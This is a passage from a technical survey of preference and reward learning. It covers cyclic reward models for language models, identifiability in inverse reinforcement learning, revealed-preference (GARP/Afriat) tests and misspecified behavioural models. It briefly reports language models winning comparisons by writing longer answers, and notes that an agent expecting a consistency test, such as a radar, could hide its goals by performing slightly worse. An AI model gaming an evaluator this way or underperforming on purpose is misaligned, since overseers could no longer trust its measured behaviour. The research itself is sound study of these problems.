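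The evidence that these methods improve language models is mixed. On four data sets that Zhang and colleagues built to contain cycles, their model predicted every choice correctly, while Bradley–Terry predicted 50% to 63%. A single scale can get at most two of the three choices in a cycle right, so Bradley–Terry could not have scored above 67%, though they compare its results to random guessing. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the new model scored 82.3% against Bradley–Terry's 74.9% with a small underlying language model, but only 91.9% against 90.6% with a larger one. Language models trained with the new model usually won more comparisons than those trained with Bradley–Terry, but they also wrote longer answers. After a correction for length, they often did worse.

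Another problem is that a model that can represent any pattern of choices can't show that a pattern is a mistake, so it will learn careless choices as readily as considered ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) instead corrects or downweights comparisons that form cycles and conflict with a reward model checked against human-verified data. Its labels, produced by people and language models together, matched human judgments in 93% of objective cases and 84% of subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for labels from people alone. But this could also remove cycles that reflect real disagreement. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) models the transitive and cyclic parts of preferences separately, which at least keeps the cyclic part visible.

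A model trained without the single scale may or may not make consistent choices. As of March 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reported that no known study had tested such models with GARP.

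## Inverse reinforcement learning: what a consistency test adds

Reward models learn from comparisons that people make on request. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer infers a reward from what someone does over time, when each action can change the choices that follow. The observer needs three inputs:

- An environment, which lists the possible situations (called states), the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state.
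- Observed behaviour, usually summarised as a policy, which gives the person's action in every state.
- A behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the person chooses, for instance that they always take the best action.

The output is a set of rewards, one for each step, that would lead to the observed behaviour under the behavioural model. Most methods assume that people add up their rewards but give less weight to later ones. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

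Suppose Ana plays two rounds with the same proposer, who opens with (10, 14). The second offer is (10, 14) again if she accepts and (24, 14) if she refuses. She wants only money and will accept the second offer either way. With a discount factor of γ, refusing at first is worth 24γ to her and accepting is worth 10 + 10γ, so she refuses if γ is above 5/7. An observer who treated the first round as a choice between (10, 14) and (0, 0) would find that her refusal contradicts her acceptance of (8, 14) elsewhere, although a patient person who wants only money would refuse to get the higher second offer.

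### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, noted that many rewards can make the same policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Such a reward extends total indifference to decisions made over time.

Ng and Russell respond by choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This avoids the zero reward but doesn't test anything, because a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each state, and 0 for anything else, makes the person's policy the only optimal one, whatever it is. So if rewards can depend on actions, no behaviour in a single environment can fail a consistency test, just as no pattern of answers to distinct offers can fail without D. Contradictions become possible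 if rewards can depend only on outcomes, such as payoffs, and the observer sees choices from several menus or environments.

Potential shaping is a subtler source of ambiguity. It assigns every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and adds γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Along any path, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ(starting state), which no action can change, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward.

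### Testing behaviour over time

An observer who knows the environment can calculate how often each policy leads to each step, giving later steps less weight. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that a policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each step, multiplied by these weighted frequencies. Each environment can therefore be treated as a menu of policies. A record of choices is consistent if a single reward function ranks the chosen policy above the alternatives on every menu.

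Because values are sums, contradictions are sums too. For each comparison, write down the change from the refused option to the chosen one. Some reward fits a finite list of comparisons unless a selection of these changes, each multiplied by a positive number, adds up to zero. Ben's two choices, for example, give the changes (−3, 3) and (1, −4). No positive multiples of these cancel, which is why a linear reward with two negative weights could fit them. D adds two changes that can never make things worse, (1, 0) and (1, 1), and then

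(−3, 3) + (1, −4) + (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 0).

These are the four steps of his cycle.

To run such a test, the observer must know what else the person could have done. If Ben takes (5, 5) because nobody told him that (6, 6) was available, he will seem to have chosen the worse of two options. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues (2020) showing that mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic for the inferred reward.

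The observer must also know what the person believed. Ana's refusal makes sense if she expects a better second offer, even if that offer never comes. An observer who may attribute any expectation to her can explain either a refusal or an acceptance, as with proposers in the ultimatum game.

Her aims must also stay the same throughout the record. If they change, each half could pass the test while the whole fails. The observer has to describe those aims in enough detail, too. For example, two friends who alternate between (10, 0) and (0, 10) may want equal totals. A reward based only on the day's payoffs can't make alternating strictly better than choosing the same division every day, so the state must include who got the money last time.

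A consistency test can reveal a mistaken assumption that is easy to miss when fitting a model. Suppose someone chooses 10 dollars today over 15 tomorrow, but 15 dollars in 31 days over 10 in 30. If the daily discount factor γ is constant and rewards depend only on the amount, the first choice implies that 10 dollars is worth more than γ times 15 dollars, and the second implies the reverse, so no reward function fits both. A logit model with γ = 0.5 can still make the first choice nearly certain and give the second a probability of about one half, because it values money a month away at almost nothing. An observer using this model would conclude that the person is extremely impatient and miss that the discount factor isn't constant.

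### Afriat's theorem as a method of IRL

Most IRL methods assume that the agent maximises something. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, tests that assumption first. In the main application, drones change how they fly and record how a radar responds. The test treats the drones' movements as prices and the radar's use of its resources as purchases. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019), an earlier paper on this application, notes that the observer actively probes the agent, whereas in classical IRL the observer only watches.

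Let pₖ be the prices in observation k and xₖ the basket bought. The observer looks for numbers φₖ and λₖ, with every λₖ positive, such that

φₛ − φₖ ≤ λₖ·pₖ·(xₛ − xₖ) for all k and s.

Linear programming can settle whether such numbers exist. If they don't, no strictly increasing utility function explains the purchases. If they do, one function that explains them is

U(x) = the smallest value, over all k, of φₖ + λₖ·pₖ·(x − xₖ).

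Suppose a shopper buys one apple and four loaves when apples cost 2 dollars and loaves 1 dollar, then four apples and one loaf after the prices swap. She spends 6 dollars each time, and the other basket would have cost 9. Setting both φs to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities and gives

U = min{2·apples + loaves, apples + 2·loaves} − 6.

If each good then costs 1 dollar and she has 6 dollars to spend, this function predicts that she will buy three of each. But her purchases rule out only the baskets with no apples or no loaves. Krishnamurthy therefore argues for reporting all the utilities that fit and all the predictions that follow from them.

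In this test, the assumption that utility increases rules out total indifference.

Krishnamurthy also gives a version for noisy measurements. It compares the smallest slack that makes the inequalities hold with the slack that measurement error could require. If the observer knows how the errors are distributed, the chance of wrongly rejecting a true maximiser stays at or below a chosen level. However, an agent that expects such a test can work against it. Krishnamurthy discusses how a radar could hide its utility by performing slightly worse.

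### Agents who choose how much attention to pay

Some apparent mistakes may be reasonable economies of attention. Krishnamurthy presents a test for this by Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean (2015). The observer records how often an agent takes each action in each true state, in at least two environments. The rewards differ between environments, but the prior probabilities and the cost of attention must be the same. Two conditions then have to hold:

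- Given what each action reveals about the state, no other action would have done better on average.
- Moving the agent's ways of paying attention around among the environments would not raise the total reward.

Suppose half of all parts in a factory are faulty. An inspector earns 1 dollar for each correct verdict in one job and 10 dollars in another, and is right 90% of the time in the first job and 70% in the second. The average earnings for one part from each job total 0.90 + 7.00 = 7.90 dollars. Swapping the two levels of attention would give 0.70 + 9.00 = 9.70 dollars for the same total cost of attention, so no cost of attention can explain this behaviour.

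This conclusion depends on knowing the rewards. If the observer has to infer them, the same record fits an inspector who had more to gain from the first job. A constant reward with a zero cost of attention fits every record. Krishnamurthy excludes that solution by requiring the inequalities to hold with a margin, but the observer still can't tell which job had the larger reward.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) show that the condition on attention is a special case of GARP. They use Blackwell's dominance order, which ranks one source of information above another if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. Unlike D, this order requires no assumption about what the agent values, because better information never lowers the expected reward of someone who uses it optimally, whatever the reward is and leaving aside the resources needed to acquire it.

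### PEARL

*Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (Grześkiewicz, 2025) combines a GARP check with a fitted utility function in an algorithm called PEARL (Preference Extraction and Reward Learning). For each purchase, PEARL calculates the cheapest basket that the current utility function rates at least as highly as the basket bought. A shopper who maximises that function could not have got the same utility for less, so PEARL adjusts the function to reduce the gap between this basket's cost and what the shopper spent. A constant utility function does badly by this measure because it rates an empty basket as highly as any other, so the gap is everything the shopper spent.

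In a simulation with two goods and 160 purchases, a neural-network version of PEARL had an average prediction error of 0.009 units, compared with 1.984 for the best of seven standard machine-learning methods. With random errors in the purchases, the figures were 0.238 and 1.857. Only the neural-network version outperformed the alternatives in every noisy case, although Grześkiewicz draws this conclusion about PEARL in general. With five goods, a version that used the same formula as the simulated shoppers had an error of 2.664, worse than the best standard method's 2.107.

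PEARL's treatment of inconsistent purchases is also flawed, because it multiplies every basket by the same fraction, which leaves the contradictions in place. If both baskets shrink by a third, the shopper who twice spent 9 dollars when the other basket cost 6 has now twice spent 6 dollars when the other basket cost 4, and the conflict remains. Afriat's guarantee that a suitable utility exists therefore doesn't extend to PEARL's adjusted data. Afriat's index avoids this problem by shrinking the budget without shrinking the other basket.

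Even when the data are consistent, PEARL assumes fixed tastes and an increasing, concave utility function. Grześkiewicz acknowledges that these assumptions may suit supermarket shopping better than other decisions.

### Wrong assumptions about the agent

The standard behavioural models are wrong in most applications, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes. Skalse and Abate work out how much this matters for three of them:

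- Optimality, in which the person always takes a best action.
- Boltzmann rationality, which applies the logit formula to the long-run values of actions.
- Maximal causal entropy, in which the person also values keeping their actions random.

They find that ambiguity about the reward causes no problems under any of these models if the observer uses the reward in the environment where it was learned. If the environment changes at all, nothing guarantees that the reward will still work.

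Potential shaping shows why. Suppose the observer learns a reward with γ = 0.90, and the reward includes shaping with Φ = 1,000 for one state and 0 for the others. The shaping terms cancel at γ = 0.90, but at γ = 0.89 they amount to a bonus of 10 for every visit to that state. Since Φ can be as large as we like, the bonus can outweigh everything the person cares about.

A small change in probabilities can do the same. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. A reward of 1,000 for reaching A and −1,000 for reaching B averages zero, so it has no effect on behaviour. If the probability of A rises to 51%, the average becomes 20.

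These are worst cases among all the rewards that fit. A method that favours small rewards may avoid them, but the behaviour itself doesn't exclude them.

An error in the behavioural model can also lead to the wrong reward. Skalse and Abate prove that, if the observer wants the correct ranking of all policies, Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy tolerate only a mistake about how random the person is, and the optimality model tolerates none. If the observer needs only the best policy, assuming Boltzmann rationality is safe as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. None of the three models tolerates wrong transition probabilities. They tolerate a wrong discount factor only where actions have no effect on what happens next.

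In Ana's two-round game, an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can infer a motive that she doesn't have. Suppose she wants only money and has γ = 0.9, so she refuses the opening offer. An observer who assumes γ = 0.5 calculates that, to someone who wants only money, accepting was worth 15 dollars and refusing 12. Using Fehr and Schmidt's formula with β = 0, the observer would conclude that α is above 1/2, and therefore that Ana strongly dislikes being behind.

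### Separating what people want from how they choose

If the observer tries to learn the behavioural model along with the reward, behaviour alone can't separate the two, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases and errors. A pair (p, R) fits if applying p to R gives the person's policy.

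Every possible reward is compatible with the observed policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every state, so more data can't narrow down the reward.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Three very simple pairs fit any policy:

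| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and copies the person's behaviour | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else |

Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, and these three contain little more than that, so in a reasonable programming language they are close to the shortest possible. A realistic description would also have to specify the person's biases, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, based on informal arguments, that it must therefore be longer.

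Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If p and R fit, so do −R and a planner that treats every reward as its opposite. The second description adds only two minus signs, so simplicity is not a strong reason to prefer either one.

Opposite rewards can also fit without a strange planner, if the observer doesn't know what the person believes. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want the money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that his cards are better. Watching her play when she knew Bob's hand would normally show which she wants, but only if we assume that she then acts to get it.

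Acting on the inferred reward could have serious consequences. For any policy a helper follows, there is a possible reward under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

### What a dominance order contributes

The test of Castillo and colleagues avoids this problem by restricting both the reward and the planner. Ana's answers to five distinct offers show that neither restriction is enough alone.

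| Reward | Planner | Can the answers fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | No |
| Must respect D | Any | No |
| Any | Always picks the better option | No |
| Must respect D | Always picks the better option | Yes |

D mainly rules out the opposite reward. Suppose Dan accepts (18, 18) because he wants the money. Under the opposite reward, he would make the same choice because he dislikes money and always picks what he likes least. He would then rank (18, 18) below (0, 0), which D forbids.

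But D is an assumption about what people value. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that observation alone can't supply them. Even if Ana chose (10, 14) directly over (8, 14), this would support D only if she picks what she prefers. If she picked what she liked least, the same choice would show that she prefers (8, 14).

One objection is that nobody seriously believes people aim for what they dislike. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about what others want and how rational they are, but argue that this agreement must come from shared assumptions that go beyond behaviour and simplicity. D makes one such assumption explicit, so others can dispute it, for instance by pointing to the responders who refuse generous offers.

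### Modelling bias and noise

Researchers who study biased agents accept that they must make assumptions, and try to make them realistic. Owain Evans and colleagues (2016) modelled people with an approximation of hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + kt. With k = 1, 15 dollars tomorrow is worth 7.50 today, less than 10 dollars now. But 15 dollars in 31 days is worth 47 cents today, and 10 dollars in 30 days only 32 cents. Hyperbolic discounting therefore fits the two choices that no constant discount factor could explain.

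Skalse and Abate report mixed evidence on how well this approach works. Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021) found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that more accurate models reduce them. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the behavioural model from data and ran into significant practical difficulties.

Joey Hong and colleagues (2023) identified conditions under which a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate object that it is unclear whether these conditions usually hold. They add that two rewards can be close by Hong and colleagues' measure of distance but very different in practice.

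A richer behavioural model also lets more records pass, so a pass is weaker evidence of why the person chose as they did. Someone who takes 10 dollars today over 15 tomorrow may discount hyperbolically or have a bill due today. Repeating the question on a day when nothing is due would help distinguish these explanations.
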